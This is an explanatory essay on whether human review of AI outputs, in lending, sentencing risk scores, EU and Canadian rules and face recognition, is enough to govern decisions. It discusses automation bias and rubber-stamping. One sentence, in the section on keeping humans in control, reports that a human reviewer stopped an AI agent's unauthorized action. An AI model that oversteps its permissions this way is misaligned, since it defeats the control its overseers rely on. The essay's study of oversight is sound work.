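# Is human oversight enough to govern AI decisions?

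## What it means for a person to oversee an AI decision

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system, judges its output and can intervene. It is the usual response to worries about AI in lending, hiring, medicine and public services. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper that draws on policing, describes review or approval by a person as the most common safeguard offered for AI in high-stakes settings. Defenders of such review hold that a person keeps control of a decision as long as they can reject what the system proposes. Critics reply that approval is only a formality when the person giving it cannot judge the proposal.

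A bank might use an AI system to score applications for small-business loans. The system rates a baker's application as high risk and recommends refusal, and a credit analyst has to confirm or change that result before the bank writes to him. Her screen shows the score, four lines of reasons and two buttons. She presses "confirm", and the bank's file records her name, the time and the decision. Anyone who opens the file later will see that a person refused the loan, but it is harder to tell whether she decided anything. The entry would be the same whether she read the baker's accounts, noticed that his takings fell only while roadworks closed the street, and still concluded that the debt was too large, or pressed the button because the score was red.

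The *output* is what the AI system produces for checking, which here is a score with a recommendation but could also be a text, a finished decision or a proposed action. The *reviewer* is the person who must check the output and can accept, change or reject it. An *override* is her decision to depart from it. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions, as distinct from the company that built it. *Formal validation*, or rubber-stamping, means approving an output according to procedure without assessing whether it is right. *Meaningful review* requires a reviewer with the information, competence, time and authority to reach a different result.

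The bank cannot tell from the number of overrides whether its analysts are reviewing the scores. One analyst may check forty files and agree with every score, while another reverses every tenth score just to look busy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, considers a process automated in effect if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). That habit is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's advice, or to take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, with too little independent checking.

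The analyst's click is also a small part of how the bank decides. Someone chose the data behind the score, set the cut-off for refusal and may have written a procedure for bakers who complain. All of this is part of *decision governance*, the rules, checks and responsibilities that determine how an organisation makes, justifies and corrects a decision, and how the people affected can challenge it. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT CISR, a business-research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides a decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the outcome. The analyst works in the acting part, and unless the bank arranges otherwise, she has no say in how it framed the problem and doesn't find out how the loan turned out. At One New Zealand, a telecommunications company in the briefing, every AI agent (a system that carries out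 multi-step tasks with little human involvement) has a named business owner. Unlike someone who checks outputs one at a time, the owner answers for the agent's results and works to improve it.

### Approving, stepping in and supervising

People usually call the analyst a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where human responses are used for further training. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that developers use the phrase to reassure people, with too little examination of what the oversight involves.

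Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort oversight arrangements by what happens when the person does nothing. A required approval is a "gate", since no decision is issued without the person. A veto is a "switch", which lets the person stop or alter decisions that are otherwise issued by default. An older scale of automation puts these on neighbouring steps. On one, the computer acts if the human approves, and on the next, it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those steps. The bank has three forms of oversight to choose from.

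| | Approving each case | Stepping in on exceptions | Supervising aggregate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's task | Confirm or change every score before a letter goes out | Watch the stream of decisions and stop doubtful ones | Study figures for many loans and adjust the cut-off or the model |
| If the person does nothing | The bank issues no decision | The system's decision takes effect | The system carries on as before |
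| What the baker can gain | A different result in his own case | A different result, if something draws attention to his file | Nothing on this application; later applicants may benefit |

Of these, only *case-by-case review*, in which a person approves each decision, guarantees somebody a chance to look at the baker's file before the bank acts. It is also tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the system was prone to, or concentrating on borderline grades. These design workshops recorded participants' impressions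 and did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

Stepping in on exceptions saves that effort, but whether it works depends on when the system asks and what the person can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if a system asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person is notified but has no control. It adds that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details. Similarly, an analyst who sees only the final score cannot catch the error if the system has read the baker's monthly income as his annual income.

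Supervising aggregate results can reveal patterns that no single file shows, such as a disproportionate number of refusals in one district. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *systemic oversight* and distinguishes it from real-time correction of single outputs and from a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties. In *institutional oversight*, an organisation or public body controls the system as a whole, deciding whether to use it, on what evidence, and when to stop.

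Baum and Laux go further and deny that the analyst who must click before each loan can proceed is, in that role, an overseer. She is part of the process, and clicking without judgment does not put her in a position to supervise it. They think a well-prepared person with a veto may protect applicants better. Ordinary usage is looser and counts both as overseers, as does much legal discussion in the EU. They note that writers there often equate oversight with having a human in the decision chain.

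### What a reviewer is there to deliver

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a regulator might want a human to fill. Some, such as slowing a process down or preserving jobs, have little to do with improving decisions. Four aims matter most for the baker.

One reason to have a person oversee AI decisions is to reduce errors. Crootof and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, whose MIDAS system accused people of benefit fraud and began taking their tax refunds and wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer had taken part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers contributed, and the error rate with review was still high. The state nevertheless agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

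Another aim is to attend to the individual case, because an output can be sound for most people and wrong for this one. A model of surgical risk may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can allow for that. The roadworks outside the bakery are a similar fact. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that review works for narrow tools such as a risk score because the reviewer only has to check whether the result makes sense given what else she knows, not how the system works. It argues that this division of labour breaks down with *general-purpose AI*, meaning systems built on large models that people can instruct in ordinary language to do almost any task. If the bank's system also reads the accounts and drafts the whole credit assessment, the analyst has to check the analysis that the bank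 bought the system to do for her.

The bank also owes the baker a reason that he can accept or contest. An analyst who understood the case can tell him which debt counted against him. If she did not understand it, her explanation is a rationalisation after the fact, as Crootof and colleagues put it. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, cites the old legal principle from *Morgan v. United States* that the one who hears must be the one who decides. An analyst who listens to the baker and then passes on the system's verdict has separated hearing from deciding.

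Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. A signature does at least put a name to the refusal, even if the analyst never opened the accounts and so caught no error, learned nothing about the roadworks and has no reason of her own to give. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision can fairly bear responsibility for it. They call a person without them a "liability sponge", a term borrowed from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang for someone who takes the blame for an outcome she could not affect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns against scapegoating, since human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there mainly as proof that somebody did something, though they have no figures for how many.

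The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) outlines the example of Diana, a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur who answers to regulators for a lending model's mistakes. Unlike a liability sponge, she questions the model's outputs and corrects the bad ones, though her signature would look the same.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

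Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, derive the conditions for effective oversight from its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk. They count an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions, each of which she needs to avert a harm reliably: some action open to her would avert it (causal power), she knows that the harm is coming and which action would help (epistemic access), she is able to carry out that action (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions).

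Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. The analyst has a button for changing the score, but if every changed score goes to a central team that restores the original by default, her button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, no better than a stop button that does not work. They distinguish this from an option that is merely unattractive. If she must write a two-page justification for each override, she still has causal power, though she may use it less.

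Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation. The analyst needs the baker's accounts and a working idea of what the score measures, where it tends to go wrong, and what follows if she changes the result. She can be ignorant of much about the model as long as she knows enough to recognise and correct a bad refusal.

Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. It fails when a person is exhausted or drugged, and also when the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles; reviewing the hundredth loan file of the day might have the same effect. In restating the four conditions, the EDPS replaces self-control with "agency" and asks whether the operator can override the system when appropriate. Elsewhere it stresses that operators must not fear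 consequences from their employer for doing so, which makes oversight depend partly on the manager's conduct and not only on the analyst's alertness.

An overseer has fitting intentions if she means to reduce risk while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. An analyst whose bonus depends on how many files she closes has a reason to aim at something else, even if she means no harm. The EDPS summarises experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and credit. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

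Sterz and colleagues reach their conditions for effective oversight by conceptual argument. They deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague because effectiveness comes in degrees and different settings call for different amounts of it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. The difference matters to a bank because it can examine an analyst's powers, knowledge and working conditions before she reviews any loans, while results take longer to appear and some never do. A baker who is wrongly refused a loan has no chance to repay it, so the mistake may not show up in the bank's figures.

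An overseer can have full causal power and still provide only formal validation. The analyst may have a working override button, and her overrides may stand, but she can still confirm a score without knowing whether it is right. In every such case she lacks epistemic access, because without an assessment she cannot tell that there is anything to avert. This may be because the bank never showed her the accounts. Or she may have them but be too tired to read them, which is a failure of self-control, or not care to, which is a failure of intention. A better override button would help in none of these cases, and a fuller explanation of the score would do little for an analyst who is too tired or indifferent to read it.

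Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible. In their view, an analyst who never had access to the accounts is not morally responsible for missing a wrongful refusal, although the law may treat her differently and her employer may well blame her. Moral responsibility would instead fall on whoever had the knowledge and the power, which could include the managers who decided what to put on her screen. Gaube and colleagues describe a position like hers as giving people the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm, and they warn that it creates an illusion of human control.

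## The view that human oversight is sufficient

On this view, an AI output is advice. It has no effect until someone acts on it, and if that person is competent and free to reject it, the decision is theirs, like any other they make with help. The bank's analyst already works from a credit bureau's report, the baker's accounts and perhaps a valuer's estimate of his premises. If the valuer's estimate is wrong and she refuses the loan because of it, people still regard the refusal as her decision.

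Existing lending duties then apply to her and to the bank. Her employer and her profession set standards for assessing a borrower, the baker can complain or appeal, and he may be able to sue if the bank's carelessness harms him. None of this depends on which tool she used. Defenders can count that as an advantage over rules written for AI, because lawmakers do not have to predict how the next system will work and the bank cannot blame its software. Similarly, a physician who prescribes the wrong drug on a program's suggestion is responsible for the error, much as if she had misread a textbook.

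Defenders can also argue that the fair comparison is between an analyst's decisions with an algorithm's score and her decisions without it, since an analyst working without a score also gets tired and has her own prejudices. There is some evidence that human review improves on a score alone, since child-welfare staff have caught errors in one.

This version of the view demands more than the slogan "a human decides", because it requires a person with real competence and authority. Its defenders can therefore agree that rubber-stamping is worthless. They would treat it as a failure to do the job, which the bank should handle as it would handle an analyst who never opens the accounts. The argument also covers only case-by-case review. If the bank's system issues refusals by default and the analyst can only veto them, its output is already a decision rather than advice by the time she sees it.

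### Oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes in some detail what such a person needs to oversee a high-risk system. High-risk systems include those used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The bank's system would be high-risk if the baker borrows in his own name, because the Act's list covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, not companies.

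Most of Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the company that builds the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The article also lists what the overseer must be able to do.

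| Ability required by Article 14 | What it could mean for the analyst |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | She knows that the score reacts to any fall in takings, whatever caused it |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may be agreeing with a red score because it is red |
| Interpret the output correctly | She reads "high risk" as a comparison with similar borrowers and not as a fact about this baker |
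| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can approve the loan against the recommendation |
| Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe stop | She can halt the scoring if every file from one district comes back red |

AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, titles this list "Understanding and Autonomy" in its *Human oversight guideline*. The analyst needs to understand what she is looking at and be free to act on it.

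An analyst can have every ability listed in Article 14 without using any of them. The clearest example is awareness of automation bias, since a person can know about the tendency and still give in to it. Article 14 also treats this bias as most important in systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, even though their outputs are supposed to be harmless because they are only advice.

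Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera feed against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The legislators explain in recital 73 of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate checks can be enough. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the rule does not apply if the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in those settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

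By requiring a second reviewer, the legislators accepted that one competent reviewer is not always enough. A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes, but helps much less if both are looking at the same blurred image and know that the system has already reported a match.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the bank, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Together the two articles address many of the conditions for an effective overseer that Sterz and colleagues set out. They cover her power to change the result and her access to the relevant knowledge, and "support" could be read to include enough time and rest. They do little to ensure that she wants to find errors.

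The bank does not have to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which count as high-risk because of their use and not because they are part of a regulated product such as a lift, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed these duties and took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Under the new timetable in Article 113, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles, apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The bank must already comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

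The structure of the EU AI Act suggests that human oversight is not enough. Article 14, which requires oversight, is one of several requirements for high-risk systems. A provider that fully meets it must also manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, inform deployers about how the system performs, and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Much of this would be unnecessary if a competent overseer could be relied on to catch whatever went wrong.

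### Judges and risk scores

American courts have come closer to treating human discretion as the safeguard that makes a tool acceptable. Two state supreme courts did so for scores that predict whether an offender will reoffend.

The Indiana case came first, in 2010. Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department had given him 41 points on the LSI-R, a questionnaire about an offender's life and record, which put him in the "High Risk/Needs" category. A probation officer fills in the form using records and her own judgment of matters such as the offender's attitudes and companions. A second test indicated a high probability of substance dependence. Neither tool is AI in the present sense, but a judge, like the analyst, receives a rating made by a method that is not her own. The trial judge mentioned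 both results and sentenced Malenchik to six years, two of them suspended.

In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence and held that scoring instruments "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision. A score cannot itself count as a reason for a longer sentence, but it can help a judge decide whether to suspend part of the sentence, what conditions to attach to probation and which treatment to order. An intermediate appeals court had objected that standardised scoring undercuts the judge's duty to fit the sentence to the individual. The supreme court disagreed and left it to trial judges to give the scores appropriate weight. It added that defendants see their scores in the report prepared for sentencing and can offer evidence against them.

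The court also cited research that instruments of this kind predict risk more accurately than officers' clinical judgment. That is a good reason to show judges the scores, but it is in tension with a safeguard that relies on judges' freedom to disagree with them. If the instrument predicts risk better, a judge who replaces its estimate with her own may make the sentence worse. The court could largely avoid this problem because a sentence depends on much besides risk, including the gravity of the offence. That reasoning applies less to a credit analyst, who mostly has to judge whether the borrower will repay.

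Even with a written court record, it can be hard to tell how a score affected a decision. In one passage, the trial judge said that Malenchik's risk of reoffending was "quite high" and mentioned the two tests alongside that remark, but the transcript has no punctuation there. The Indiana Supreme Court said it could not tell whether the judge was citing the scores as the basis for calling the risk high or starting a new sentence about what they meant for treatment. It upheld the sentence because the judge had given plenty of other reasons, including Malenchik's criminal history and his being on probation at the time.

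Wisconsin's court faced a harder case because the tool's developer kept its workings secret. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares a person's history with data on other offenders and rates risk from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to a total of six years of confinement, followed by five of supervision.

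In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS score because the developer, Northpointe, would not disclose how it weighed the factors. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report and argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. Loomis also objected that COMPAS describes groups, while he had a right to an individual sentence. The court agreed that COMPAS describes groups, but relied on the judge to individualize the sentence. The state's corrections department predicts that its staff will disagree with such a score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool misses, and the court expected judges to use the same discretion.

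The court attached conditions to that discretion. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence is, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report with COMPAS scores must warn in writing, among other things, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that some studies questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.

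Loomis's own judge had not had those warnings. The court still upheld the sentence, because the judge had explained at a later hearing that it would have been the same without the scores. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had made no reference to COMPAS, so nobody was arguing that the other reasons were too weak. But the judge was describing his own reasoning after the fact, and nobody can test his claim by repeating the sentencing without the report. If the claim was correct, the scores made no difference to the sentence in the case that established how judges may use them. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, is among those who have criticised the ruling.

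Two Wisconsin Supreme Court justices agreed with the result but were uneasy about the majority's reasoning. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, and that the majority had used the two terms interchangeably. Justice Shirley Abrahamson reported that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and had received few answers. Over her dissent, the court had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief on the subject. She would have required trial judges to set out the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The court, which had been unable to understand the tool itself, instead left trial judges to decide how much weight to give it.

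### Canada's rule for high-impact decisions

Canada's federal government requires a human decision-maker for higher-impact automated systems. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, officials assess each system before using it and assign it one of four impact levels. At Levels I and II, where effects are brief or probably reversible, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At Level III, where effects can be difficult to reverse, and Level IV, where they are often irreversible, a human must make the final decision, and humans must intervene at specific points in the process.

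The 2023 text did not describe what the human has to do before deciding. In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Government of Canada proposed keeping the rule and adding that humans review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and can override them. It also proposed that departments record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects and use these records to correct problems. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 and, in its *Progress on AI in government*, listed stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the improvements.

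The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, even when the officer makes the final decision. Under the 2023 version, a Level IV system also needed a published review involving at least two outside experts, recurring staff training with proof of completion, and approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. Canada's rule therefore supports only part of the view that human oversight is sufficient, because it requires a human decision when the stakes are high but also regulates the advice that the human receives.

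### Keeping humans in control

Politicians tend to put the idea more broadly. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham was concerned more with a point at which AI improves itself without human direction than with loan decisions. Britain intends to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

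The principle of human control leaves most practical questions open. A bank could claim to honour it by having an analyst approve every loan, by giving her a veto she never uses, or by holding a quarterly meeting about default rates. The principle also does not specify who must be in control or what that person has to know. Britain is not proposing to rely on oversight alone, since the planned compact also lists disclosure and independent checks.

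People sometimes stop an AI system in time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, reported in 2026 that a human reviewer had stopped an AI agent's unauthorized action. The institute also warned against relying on such vigilance.

Every version of the view assumes that the person can tell when the output is wrong. The judges in Indiana and Wisconsin had the offender's record and could form an opinion without the score. Practitioners quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, caution that oversight is not a "catchall", because it needs someone with enough AI literacy, training and authority to understand when something might be wrong.

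The existing duties depend on the same assumption. A professional standard requires an analyst to notice what a competent analyst would have noticed. If her screen shows only the score, no competent analyst could notice that the system had misread the baker's income. She has then met the standard, and the baker may struggle to show that she did anything wrong. He can still appeal, but the colleague who hears the appeal also has to find the error and may be looking at the same screen.

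## The view that human oversight is necessary but not sufficient

People who hold this view want to keep human oversight, but they deny that a rule requiring someone to review AI outputs is enough to control the decisions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Review governs a decision only if the reviewer can notice a wrong output and change it.
2. A reviewer who does not understand an output cannot reliably notice that it is wrong.
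3. Many reviewers do not understand the outputs they review.
4. Therefore, a requirement of review does not by itself govern decisions.

Premise 1 is conceptual. If the bank's analyst would confirm a score whether it was right or wrong, the score determines the outcome of the baker's application, and the analyst's review only delays the letter. Gaube and colleagues likewise hold that oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the overseer's intervention has an effect.

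Premise 2 is largely empirical. Understanding an output here means knowing what it claims and what would count against it. The analyst may catch a mistake without this understanding, for instance because the baker phones to complain, but the bank cannot count on that. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that researchers agreed spotting and correcting mistakes is a crucial part of oversight, but that most work on the subject either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is conceptual. The premise therefore has more support from laboratory studies than from workplaces.

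Premise 3 is entirely empirical, and whether it is true varies from one workplace to another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that much of the oversight of generative AI falls to ordinary users, because chatbot providers tell them to check important information themselves. Many of those users ask a question because they do not know the answer. General-purpose AI also produces analyses that a reviewer could verify only by redoing the work, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, adds that review turns into "ceremonial" sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough. None of this establishes what share of reviewers face these problems.

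The conclusion is only that an organisation can satisfy the requirement with reviewers who do not govern decisions well, which is consistent with other reviewers doing so. Someone who thinks that review by a competent person with real authority is sufficient could therefore accept all four steps and ask for a stricter rule. The critics would answer that the bank then depends on whatever makes its analyst competent, such as her training, time and access to the accounts, and that requiring review does not by itself ensure she has any of these.

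### How much an approval is worth

Some invented figures show how little a signature can add. Suppose that the bank's system gets 95% of applications right, and that the analysts approve 98% of its right outputs and 95% of its wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an approved output is right. It is easiest to follow with 10,000 applications:

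1. The system gets 9,500 applications right and 500 wrong.
2. The analysts approve 98% of the 9,500 right outputs, which is 9,310.
3. They approve 95% of the 500 wrong outputs, which is 475.
4. They therefore approve 9,785 outputs in total, of which 9,310 are right. That is about 95.15%.

In symbols, P(right | approved) = (0.98 × 0.95) ÷ (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.931 ÷ 0.9785 ≈ 0.9515.

Before anyone looked at the output, the bank could be 95% confident that it was right. The analysts' approval adds only about 0.15 of a percentage point, because they approve 98% of right outputs and 95% of wrong ones. If they approved only 20% of wrong outputs, an approval would raise the bank's confidence to 98.9%.

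The overrides in this example make the bank's decisions less accurate. The analysts reject 215 outputs, of which 190 were right and 25 were wrong. If every override reverses the system's recommendation, the analysts correct 25 mistakes and introduce 190, leaving the bank with 9,335 right decisions instead of the 9,500 it would have had without them.

The bank could not discover this from its approval rate. These analysts approve 97.85% of outputs, while a reviewer who approved every correct output and no wrong ones would approve 95%. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) suggest measuring how many planted errors the reviewers detect.

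### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined what governments ask of the people who oversee their algorithms. He collected 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He sorted them by the principle each emphasises.

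| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can escape the restriction by adding a person who has only a nominal part |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive; the *Malenchik* and *Loomis* rulings | People tend to use their discretion in ways that make decisions worse |
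| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients either do not help or are very hard to achieve |

The counts do not show how common each approach is around the world. Green chose the ten documents on risk assessments because the tools were controversial, and all ten fall into the group that stresses discretion. The survey also predates the final text of the EU AI Act.

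The documents that ask for meaningful input come closest to what critics want. Green identifies three parts of meaningful input in them: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. He objects that reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already disagree, that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

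These replies concern the first of two flaws that Green sees in the policies, that people cannot provide the oversight required of them. He concludes from a large body of experiments and field studies that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The second flaw is that requiring review makes poor systems look acceptable. Some official guidance, for example, treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often, which implies that a good reviewer regularly overrides it. Green thinks an agency should either improve a system that needs so many corrections or stop using it.

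He also describes how agencies can claim the advantages of both human and machine. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when people criticised it, the service called it only a second opinion for staff to review. The law can encourage such descriptions. *Humanwashing* points to a proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave developers a reason to mention a human in the loop without explaining what that person did.

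Green believes that legitimacy would remain a problem even if reviewers were excellent. A perfect reviewer of face matches would make police surveillance more accurate, and people who object to the surveillance itself would find it harder to be heard. That argument will persuade only those who already think the surveillance is wrong. His broader claim, that review requirements lead governments to adopt tools they should reject, is plausible but hard to prove, because it depends on what governments would have done without the requirements. He supports it with examples, including *Loomis*, one of the most important.

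Green objects that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin gave judges conflicting guidance on COMPAS, praising risk scores as a source of better information while warning that they might be wrong or biased. He also sees a contradiction in the limits on their use. Judges have no reason to consult a score that may only support a sentence they would have imposed anyway, and scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences.

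The court gave a partial answer by listing uses in which a score could make a difference, such as setting the terms of supervision or diverting low-risk offenders from prison. But diversion is hard to reconcile with the rule that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison, because if a low score keeps one borderline offender out, a high score may be the reason another goes in. The law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score makes an offender much less likely to avoid prison.

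### Who takes the blame

Requiring human review also affects who gets blamed when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, extends the idea of a "liability sponge" by comparing the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were feeding water into the system. They had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. News reports nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on "human error", meaning errors by the operators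 and not by the designers or managers.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they reacted wrongly to a stall they had time to correct. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as having worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the pilots are the only part of the system that could have failed in an accident like this one.

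Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident. As a counterexample, she describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The contrast matters for the bank's analyst because her signature makes it look as if she could have prevented a wrongful refusal, even if her screen gave her no means of recognising one.

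A case from Detroit comes closer to her situation. In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a shop there. The New York Times' *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) reports that an examiner with the Michigan State Police searched a database of 49 million photos for a face in the shop's security video. Robert Williams's driving-licence photo ranked ninth among 243 possible matches, according to CBS News (2021). The examiner sent it to the Detroit police under a warning in bold capitals that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

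Detectives put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who had reviewed the video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours. Williams recalls that when he held a picture of the thief next to his own face, a detective said the computer must have got it wrong. On the evening of the theft he had posted a video of himself driving home from work, but nobody had checked whether he had an alibi. The prosecutor dropped the case two weeks after the arrest.

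The examiner, the contractor and the detectives had all handled the match, but their judgments were not three independent layers of review. Face-search software selects people who resemble the person in the picture, so a witness who compares a line-up with the same video is likely to choose the person the software chose. Like an approval from the bank's analysts, her identification was probably almost as likely if the match was wrong as if it was right.

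Green writes that all three companies behind the system blamed its human operators. Their comments to The New York Times were milder. A manager at DataWorks Plus said that the investigation sounded thin, the chief executive of Rank One questioned whether the contractor counted as an eyewitness, and NEC said that a face match alone cannot positively identify anyone. All three still faulted how the police had used the match. James Craig, Detroit's police chief, told CBS News that facial recognition had not failed and blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and removed a commanding officer from his post.

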